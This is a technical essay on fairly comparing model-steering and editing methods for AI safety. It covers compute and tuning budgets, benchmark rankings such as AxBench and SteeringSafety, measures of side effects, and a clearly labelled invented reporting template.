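GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train. By a rough calculation, a fifth of that, which is about what Gemma Scope took to build, would run Gemma 2 9B over 3.4 trillion tokens. If the alternative is a 93-token prompt that the server doesn't store and so must process again for each query, the prompt would use as much compute as building all of Gemma Scope only after about 36 billion queries.

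But no single project needs more than 400 SAEs. Making one SAE with 131,000 features requires running the model over about 8 billion tokens to collect activations, then training the SAE on them. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report for this size, training alone would take about 24 hours on eight Google TPU v3 chips. Together, the two steps take about as much compute as using the prompt 110 million times.

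Smaller SAEs take much less compute to train. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B in about 60 hours on two GPUs, or about four GPU-hours each. Training used about 500 million tokens per SAE, compared with 4 to 16 billion in Gemma Scope, so these SAEs may not be as good.

Dividing the cost among the projects that use an SAE is a compromise. If ten projects shared method A's fixed cost of $1,000 equally, the break-even point for each would fall from 24,975 queries to 2,475. But nobody knows in advance how many projects there will be. Counting the download cost is enough for a claim about what researchers can do with Gemma 2 today, but a claim that SAEs are a cheap way to make models safer in general should count the cost of making the SAEs the method needs for a new model.

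### Tuning as a search

A steering vector takes little compute to build but can take a lot to tune. In May 2026, *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* introduced GRACE, a procedure that treats steering as a search over layers and coefficients. Its experiments cover 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

Each trial tests one layer and one coefficient. The steered model answers 100 questions, and another language model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they express the concept and how coherent they are. The trial's result is the average of the two scores. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so nine coefficients give 720 possible settings. A search algorithm had a budget of 50 trials and used the results so far to choose each new setting.

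GRACE reduces the number of layers to search before the search begins. To build a steering vector, the researchers used five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions each, which gives 500 activation differences at every layer. GRACE measures how closely these differences point in the same direction by computing their average cosine similarity at each layer, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. It keeps the 15 layers with the highest averages. This takes almost no extra compute because the activations are already available.

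The search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of its best result with all layers allowed and 8.2 with 15 layers, a reduction of 39.8%. The best result changed by only 0.16 points on average. The number of trials varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 10.7 for all layers and 8.0 for 15.

The measure of speed compares each search with its own best result, so a search that never reaches a good layer can still look fast. This seems to matter in only a few cases, but restricting the layers noticeably hurt the result for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. With the Golden Gate concept in Gemma 2 2B, the unrestricted search found its best settings at layers 24 and 25 and scored 53 to 59. The restricted search scored only 46 to 48 because its 15 layers did not include those two. Adding layers chosen from the activations during the answer fixed this case and halved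 the number of failures.

Steering every concept at layer 20 would have made the Golden Gate vector seem to work poorly, only because it was applied at the wrong layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the best layer was 2 for a professional tone and 25 for hedging, so testing both at the same layer would have put at least one at a disadvantage.

Each trial with the 70-billion-parameter model took about five minutes on two GPUs, so 50 trials for one concept used more than eight GPU-hours. Over the whole project, the trials and their scoring took about 3,300 GPU-hours, while collecting activations and building the vectors took about 50. A comparison that counts only the compute for building would therefore miss nearly all the compute behind these results. GRACE reduces compute only if the researcher stops the search early, which requires a way to tell when it is close to its best result.

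### When more trials change the winner

Even when two methods get the same number of trials, which one wins can depend on how many trials each gets. Suppose method A scores 60 at every setting, while method B scores 80 at one setting in ten and 40 at the rest. With n random trials, B's expected best score is 80 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Trials | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 44.0 |
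| 6 | 60 | 58.7 |
| 7 | 60 | 60.9 |
| 20 | 60 | 75.1 |

A scores higher with up to six trials, and B scores higher with seven or more. Readers couldn't tell how hard B is to tune if a paper reported only the best score after 20 trials, or how good B can be if it allowed only five.

Researchers in language processing studied this problem before steering became common. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number actually run. If V is the score of a random trial, the expected best of n trials is

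the sum over all scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

The term in brackets is the probability that v is the highest of the n scores. One can estimate it from trials already run, so the curve needs no extra compute.

In one test by Dodge and colleagues, on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression did better than a neural network when each had fewer than about 10 trials, and worse when each had more. But the network's trials used more compute. The best logistic regression took 1.56 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, and the best network took 39 seconds on a GPU. For the same training time, logistic regression could have had about 25 times as many trials. They also point out that one method may have a better-chosen range of settings because people have used it for longer, which a count of trials doesn't measure.

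Their formula is biased. If three trials scored 40, 50 and 60, it would give an expected best of 56.7 instead of 60, because it assumes a new search could draw the same score twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* and derived an unbiased estimator. In a follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found that biased estimators nevertheless led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. An unbiased estimate can vary more from one set of trials to the next, which matters when researchers have only one set.

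The data behind GRACE contain a reversal of this kind. For each concept, the researchers also tried five written prompts on Gemma 3 27B, with the same questions and scoring. Averaging their results over the 20 concepts gives these scores:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting, average of the five prompts | 86.0 |
| Steering, best setting found | 87.2 |
| Prompting, best of the five prompts | 89.3 |

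Steering beats a typical prompt but loses to the best of five prompts. Counted by concept, it wins 10 of 20 comparisons against the average prompt and 3 of 20 against the best one. Steering had far more trials than prompting, so using the best of five prompts doesn't unfairly favor prompting. The best settings for both methods were chosen on the same questions used for the final score. This probably inflates both scores, and steering's more because it had more settings to choose from.

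The number of attempts also matters when someone tries to undo an intervention. Claims that a model has unlearned something depend on how much retraining the researchers used to test them.

### AxBench and the costs behind a ranking

The best-known ranking of steering methods comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 2B or 9B include a given concept while still answering the question fluently. The benchmark uses 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. A language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

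| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes an instruction to put before the question | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a low-rank change to activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a low-rank change to weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and add the concept | 0.543 |
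| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations, much like CAA | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the feature whose label gave the concept | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Adds the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction among differences between random pairs | 0.127 |
| PCA | Finds the direction in which activations vary most | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction of a trained classifier | 0.098 |
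| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make the wanted answers more likely | 0.026 |

For each concept, the steering methods generated answers to 10 instructions at 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it. Prompting had no strength to choose, so it received less tuning than the methods it beat. A wider search for the steering methods might have changed that result, since each could act at only one fixed layer in each test.

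Other tuning choices also put steering at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues chose the training settings for LoReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning by steering performance, but chose those for ReFT-r1 and the linear probe by how well these methods detected concepts. They acknowledge that their tuning may have led them to underestimate what steering can do.

The scores also leave out the compute used to build, tune and run each method. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, so the compute used to train them isn't counted. ReFT-r1 needed 144 examples per concept, at a total cost of about $0.008. That is roughly the price of generating the examples, so it seems to exclude the GPU time for training. Tuning required 140 answers per concept at each layer, or 280,000 for each steering method over the whole benchmark. Prompting didn't need this tuning, but it made every query longer.

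These compute requirements could affect a developer's choice more for some models than for others. At layer 10 of the 2B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and prompting scored 0.698, so a developer running a very large number of queries might accept the slightly lower score to avoid the longer prompts. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the scores were 0.630 and 1.075, and a small reduction in compute per query would hardly make up for the larger gap.

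SAEs did better in later work. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects features by an "output score", which estimates how well a feature can steer, and reports scores nearly three times as high as in AxBench. At layer 31 of the 9B model, SAE features scored highest among the methods that change activations. At layer 20, they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score. The SAEs were the same, so the gain came from choosing features better, though some of it may come from dropping concepts for which no feature works well.

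Jørgensen and Hansen found features by matching them to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these features, SAEs came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. For each feature they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, which makes 400 answers compared with AxBench's 140. Choosing a separate strength for each feature can't explain the improvement, because Wu and colleagues report that AxBench did the same for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all features. A more likely reason is that Jørgensen and Hansen removed features with low output scores and then kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, whereas AxBench tested LoRA on whatever concepts the benchmark contained.

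Even with a free SAE, their method needs compute to find and test the features. For most of the sites, this took up to 24 hours on a machine with H100 GPUs.

Prompting's lead is no longer secure either. *Steer Like the LLM* trains a steering method to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to the activations, with a different strength at each token, and reports that it compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. In the cost formula, removing the prompt lowers c, while the added training raises F. The method also learns from answers that the model gave when prompted, so a developer first has to find a prompt that works and use compute to generate those answers.

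## How to compare rankings and report a budget fairly

A comparison at one budget doesn't show whether the ranking holds at others. Researchers can check this by plotting the largest gain each method achieves within each budget. If method A's curve lies above method B's everywhere, A wins at any limit under that way of counting the budget. If the curves cross, the winner depends on the limit. Suppose A cuts harmful answers by 20 points with five features and by 22 with fifty, while B cuts them by 8 and 40. A wins at five features and B wins at fifty, so a paper that tested only one of these budgets could accurately report either method as the winner.

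Few studies test enough budgets to show that rankings are unlikely to cross. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) provide some evidence in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They trained a kind of SAE whose features at one layer predict the active features at the next, and compared it with seven other designs at steering eight models' sentiment and truthfulness. At equal KL, their design did best in 15 of 16 cases, and the ranking was the same at KL budgets of 0.01 and 0.10. Because KL grows roughly with the square of the push's length, this tenfold increase in KL made the pushes only about three times as long.

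### Why a safe order may not carry over

Two interventions can swap ranks when the edit budget is counted differently, even if their curves never cross under one way of counting. Suppose each feature that intervention A changes cuts harmful answers by 6 points and lowers the MMLU score by 3, while each feature that intervention B changes cuts harmful answers by 4 points and lowers the MMLU score by 1. A cuts harmful answers more per feature changed, but B cuts them more per MMLU point lost (4 points versus 2).

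| Budget | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 features | 18 | 12 |
| 6 features | 36 | 24 |
| MMLU loss of 3 points | 6 | 12 |
| MMLU loss of 6 points | 12 | 24 |

A wins at every number of features and B wins at every level of damage. A achieves 1.5 times as much per feature but does three times as much damage. In general, if the gain per feature is a and the damage per feature is d, A wins on features but loses on damage when

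1 < a(A)/a(B) < d(A)/d(B).

The same holds for norm, KL or compute in place of damage, since each method converts features into these quantities at its own rate.

If intervention A has a larger gain than intervention B at every number of features K, and does no more damage at any K, then A ranks above B whether the budget limits the number of features or the damage. B's best setting within a damage limit uses some number of features. A does no more damage with the same number, so it is also within the limit, and its gain is larger. Researchers can check whether the condition holds by reporting gain and damage together at each K.

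Two ways of counting the budget can also agree because the quantities they measure are closely correlated. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between the length of a steering vector and its KL on unrelated prompts, across 27 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. A cap on either quantity would exclude nearly the same vectors. But this correlation is across concepts, and two different methods could still produce different KL at the same vector length.

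The same source defines efficiency as each vector's gain divided by its KL. This ratio is hard to compare between methods tested at different strengths. For small pushes, halving the coefficient halves the gain but quarters the KL, which doubles the efficiency. A method could therefore score well just because its coefficient was small.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau summarises the agreement between two rankings. For each pair of methods, one checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order. Then

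τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Suppose four methods are ranked A, B, C, D at an equal number of features and B, A, D, C at equal damage. The rankings disagree on two of the six pairs, A–B and C–D, and agree on the other four, so Kendall's τ = (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0 on average.

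Swapping two neighbors in a ranking lowers τ by the same amount at the top as at the bottom. τ would be 0.67 if the rankings disagreed only on the order of C and D, which would leave A the winner, or only on the order of A and B, which would change the winner. A report should therefore give τ and name the winner under each way of counting the budget.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares two rankings of 90 SAEs, which span five designs and six levels of sparsity on three language models. The first ranking is by interpretability, measured by testing whether another language model can use a description of a feature to predict which texts activate it. The second is by steering score from AxBench. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with τ = 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419), using a version of tau that corrects for ties. Ignoring ties, they put about 35% of the 4,005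 pairs of SAEs in opposite orders.

The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with τ at 0.54 when about 50 features were active per token. It fell to 0.18 at about 160 active features and −0.22 at about 520. Each group had only 15 SAEs, and chance alone would often give values between −0.37 and 0.37, so only the first figure is clearly different from zero. When the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved but the overall agreement disappeared.

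This study compares two scores rather than two budgets, but it still matters for a budget that counts features. The main reason to keep that count small is that people can read the features, and an SAE whose features are easy to describe is not necessarily good for changing behaviour.

### Rankings that depend on the measure of damage

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods of editing facts, using each to change 2,000 facts in Llama 3 8B. They measured the damage to answers on unrelated questions in several ways. The table shows two of these measures for five of the methods, with each method's rank among the ten. The exact-answer score is the share of questions for which the model's top answer matches the dataset's wording.

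| Method | Successful edits | Exact-answer score | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 24.1% (1st) | 0.63 (7th) |
| RECT | 96.8% | 23.5% (2nd) | 0.42 (2nd) |
| PMET | 99.2% | 21.9% (7th) | 1.15 (9th) |
| WISE | 18.0% | 20.9% (9th) | 0.09 (1st) |
| RLedit | 57.8% | 10.6% (10th) | 5.62 (10th) |

AlphaEdit ranks as the least damaging method on the exact-answer score but seventh on KL. The exact-answer score is less credible as a measure of what the edits preserved, because the unedited model scored only 21.3% and the score rose after 2,000 unrelated edits. But ranking by damage alone also favors methods that change little. WISE ranks first on KL largely for this reason, since fewer than a fifth of its edits succeeded.

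Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second dataset. Tau between the two datasets' rankings was 0.28 for the exact-answer score and 0.75 for KL. A measure whose ranking changes as much as the exact-answer score's did is a weak basis for choosing a method, although a stable ranking could still be wrong.

No published study seems to rank the same safety interventions under several edit budgets, such as features, norm and KL. One of the closest is *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which gives eight unlearning methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU. It scores the results on forgetting, privacy (how hard it is to tell that the model ever saw the data) and general usefulness, then takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. SimNPO ranks first with 0.53, RMU second with 0.52 and GradDiff last with 0.009.

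A simple average of the same three scores would leave SimNPO first but move GradDiff from last to second and RMU from second to fourth. GradDiff scores 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for usefulness but only 0.003 for privacy. The harmonic mean is more sensible here because two good scores can't make up for one near zero. A higher forgetting score is also not always better, since a model that never saw the data scores only 0.31. Still, the ranks change only because the same results are combined differently.

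### Rival proposals for a fair budget

Researchers can compare interventions that edit the same number of features. Unlike a limit on norm, KL or benchmark scores, a small feature count supports the claim that people can inspect an edit before approving it. But a researcher can lower the count without making a smaller edit by clamping the features harder, choosing a dictionary with broader features, or not counting features that only trigger the edit. The report should therefore give the clamping strength and list every feature the method uses.

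Matching KL is the best proposal for testing whether an effect comes from a particular direction, because it largely rules out the explanation that the model is more sensitive to that direction.

But a fair budget isn't enough if the test can't give a positive result. When Luo and colleagues compared CAA with their three families of control directions, they first used only 100 directions from each. The smallest possible p-value after correction was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met their threshold of 0.01. They then used 320 directions from each family, which lowered the smallest possible value to about 0.009. Vectors that switch a model's output from English to French later passed a similar test in both models tested, which suggests that the test was strict but possible to pass.

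A KL budget can miss damage done before steering starts. When Kaneko and colleagues steer, they replace the activations at every layer with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. They measure both KL and gain relative to this altered model without steering. With their design, replacing just one layer shifts predictions by an average KL of 0.048, about half of the largest steering budget. Their baseline is reasonable for isolating the effect of steering, and they report the reconstruction shift separately. But someone who uses the steered model gets both shifts, so claims about deployment should use KL measured from the original model. They also note that two edits with equal KL may not be equally specific.

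A developer choosing a method for a product mostly cares about what the model can still do, so a budget that caps the loss of capability supports a direct recommendation. The obvious way to game this budget is to measure capability with tests on which the preferred method happens to do little damage.

A less obvious way is to use too few questions and accept any loss that isn't statistically significant. If a model is right about 60% of the time and the researcher tests it before and after on separate samples of 100 questions, even a fall of 13 points would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Raj's rule avoids this by requiring the whole 95% interval to stay above the permitted loss, since using fewer questions widens the interval and makes a method less likely to pass.

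**Researchers can tune each method to its best setting.** Any fixed setting favours the methods that suit it, as *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* showed for the choice of layer, and nobody would deliberately deploy a method at a bad setting. Separate tuning supports a claim about what each method can achieve, if each gets a comparable search. A researcher can rig the comparison by giving one method more trials or better-chosen ranges, or by tuning towards a target that measures only half of the desired behaviour.

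*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of the last problem. The method corrects behaviour by changing part of the final activation just before the model turns it into scores for words. One test measures how often Llama 3.2 3B calls an external tool, such as a search engine or calculator, when it doesn't need one.

| Method | Unneeded tool calls | Correct decisions about tools |
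|---|---|---|
| No change | 100.0% | 63.2% |
| CAA | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| HeadEdit | 68.3% | 67.0% |
| SADI-Head | 5.8% | 41.1% |

SADI-Head, which changes selected attention components, is by far the best at avoiding unneeded tool calls and by far the worst at deciding when to make one, probably because it has made the model stop calling tools even when it needs them. He and colleagues chose all settings on one set of questions and reported results on another. This guards against settings that do well by chance, but only a measure that counts both unneeded and missed calls prevents a method from ranking well by reducing just one kind of error.

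### Averaging over budgets

Another proposal is to avoid choosing a budget and average over many. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, do this to compare methods that find circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on a task. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures the model's preference for the right answer, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the whole network.

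They test circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the network's connections. One score is the area under the curve of f against size, which rewards components that help performance. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which also penalises circuits that do better than the whole network (f above 1). Raising f from 1 to 1.4 at some size would improve the first score and worsen the second. On average, the same method scored best on both.

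Averaging across sizes prevents a method from winning by excelling at one convenient size. It suits a claim about general quality when nobody knows which budget users will need. But the spacing of the sizes determines how much each one counts. Half of the range lies between 50% and 100%, so under the trapezoidal rule that Mueller and colleagues use, the circuit with half the connections has a weight of 0.4. The four smallest circuits have a combined weight of 0.014. A lead of 0.5 at all four of these sizes adds 0.007 to the first score, less than the 0.008 added by a lead of 0.02 at the 50% size.

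If researchers averaged an intervention's gain over budgets of 1 to 500 features, most of the average would come from edits with hundreds of features, although people can inspect only the smallest edits. Spacing the budgets evenly on a logarithmic scale would give the range from 1 to 10 features more than a third of the weight. Either choice is defensible, but researchers should explain their choice, and the average still doesn't show whether the ranking of interventions changes with the budget.

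The unit of size also matters. MIB counts connections, and including a whole component counts as including all its outgoing connections. If each component has 50 outgoing connections, a budget of 50 lets one method choose a single component and another choose one connection from each of 50 components. If the budget counted components instead, the second method would have used 50 times as much as the first. Methods that select whole components did poorly on MIB, and Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because each component uses so much of the budget.

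### What two steering benchmarks hold equal

SteeringSafety, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, compares five steering methods on three models. All the methods use the same training and validation data and search the same range of middle layers. They differ in the prompt format used to find the steering direction, the tokens they change and where they act, and their edit budgets are not equal by any measure.

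The researchers limit KL only by filtering out some settings, so the remaining settings can still differ widely. They write that they removed settings with an average KL of less than 0.1, but they presumably meant more than 0.1, because the stated rule would discard the gentlest settings and keep the most disruptive.

Siu and colleagues divide each method's improvement on the target behaviour by its side effects. The table shows this ratio for steering against bias. DIM and ACE are both forms of ablation, while the other three methods add a direction.

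| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 5.22 | 5.46 | 6.76 |
| ACE | 2.00 | 4.08 | 2.09 |
| CAA | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| PCA | 1.77 | 2.12 | 5.18 |
| LAT | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

LAT is best in Gemma and Qwen but worst in Llama. Kendall's tau is 0.8 between the Gemma and Qwen rankings and −0.2 between the Gemma and Llama rankings. These values are imprecise because there are only five methods, but the ranking in one model can clearly be a poor guide to the ranking in another.

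The ratios also don't show the size of the effect. Even the successful attempts to reduce bias produced an improvement of less than 20%, so a high ratio may come from a small improvement with very small side effects. SteeringSafety is good at revealing side effects that a narrower test would miss, but it doesn't show which method would perform best at equal side effects, because that would require results at several strengths.

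*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more the same across methods. All four of its steering methods add a vector at the same layer of a given model. Each method uses one coefficient, chosen on separate questions, in every later test. This is realistic, since a developer can't retune a method for every unusual prompt.

The edits still differ in size. The chosen coefficient is 1 for CAA and 20 for the other methods in most models, and the benchmark doesn't match the edits by norm or KL. It also searches nine candidate values for CAA and 14 for the others.

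A method then has to pass three tests:

- The probability of the wanted answer is at least 0.70 and has risen by at least 0.15, with smaller requirements for accuracy and consistency.
- Average accuracy on general benchmarks has fallen by no more than two points.
- Under the worst of several changes to the prompt, the probability of the wanted answer is at least 80% of its normal value.

On refusal, no combination of method and model in the final comparison passed all three tests. The second test shows the problem with choosing the strength first. The formal rule picks the coefficient with the best result on the target behaviour, regardless of damage. At the strength chosen this way, ITI, which steers along a direction from a trained classifier, lowered Llama 2 7B's general accuracy by 11 points and failed the test. A weaker setting might have passed. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that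 a single setting doesn't capture the full trade-off.

The third test has a different weakness. The table shows the results for CAA on questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | Fail |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | Fail |
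| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | Fail |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | Pass |

Each question has two options, so guessing would give about 0.50. All four models end up at roughly that level, but Gemma passes because it started lower and so fell less. Any method with a normal probability of 0.625 or less could fall to 0.50 and still pass. Such a method would fail overall because the first test requires at least 0.70, but a reader who looked only at the third result would think that steering was robust in Gemma.

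### A template for reporting

A report should begin with its claim, because the claim determines the primary budget. Researchers should fix that budget before they see any results. Otherwise, if the curves for two methods cross, they can choose a budget on the side of the crossing that favours their own method. Luo and colleagues set their thresholds in advance and kept a record of every failed or abandoned run, so readers can check that the thresholds didn't change.

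A report should show the full curves even though only one budget is primary. *Steer2Edit* (2026) plots trade-off curves for steering, weight editing, full fine-tuning and a small LoRA adapter together. These methods share no natural unit of edit size, but readers can compare them by how much they change the target behaviour and how much they reduce the model's usefulness.

The following example is invented, including its numbers. It compares clamping SAE features with CAA as ways to make an 8B chat model less sycophantic.

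| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Which method reduces sycophancy more in a product that may lose a little accuracy? |
| Primary budget, fixed in advance | A loss of at most 2 points on each of MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K |
| Related behaviour to protect | Agreement with users who are right may fall by at most 2 points |
| Tuning | 60 settings for each method, on questions used for nothing else |
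| Confirmation | One chosen setting for each method, tested unchanged on new questions |
| Repeats | Five runs, each with a newly trained SAE and new examples for the CAA vector |

The next table gives the fall in sycophantic answers on the tuning questions, in percentage points, for four limits on lost accuracy.

| Permitted loss | Clamping (invented) | CAA (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6 | 3 |
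| 1 point | 9 | 7 |
| 2 points (primary) | 12 | 15 |
| 4 points | 13 | 22 |

The curves cross between one and two points. The report then lists the other costs at the settings chosen for the primary budget.

| Cost | Clamping (invented) | CAA (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Features or directions changed | 10 | 1 |
| Layers edited | 1 | 1 |
| Share of tokens changed | 8% | 100% |
| Relative norm on changed tokens | 60% | 25% |
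| KL on unrelated text, from the original model | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Compute to build, per run | 100 GPU-hours | Under 1 GPU-hour |
| Compute to tune, per run | 12 GPU-hours | 12 GPU-hours |
| Added compute per query | Under 1% | Under 1% |

On the new questions, both methods stay within the limits. Clamping reduces sycophancy by an average of 11 points, and CAA reduces it by 14. CAA's lead in the five runs is 5, 2, 4, 1 and 3 points, with a mean of 3 and a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.0. Each run counts as one observation in this interval, as each of the five random seeds does in Kaneko and colleagues' work. Treating each question as a separate observation would ignore the variation from training another SAE or choosing other examples.

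These results would support the claim that CAA reduces sycophancy more when the model may lose up to two points on each test, but not the claim that CAA is the gentler method, since its KL on unrelated text is three times as high. A developer who could accept a loss of only one point would have reason to prefer clamping, but would first have to confirm its lead on new questions, because the report did that check only for the two-point limit.
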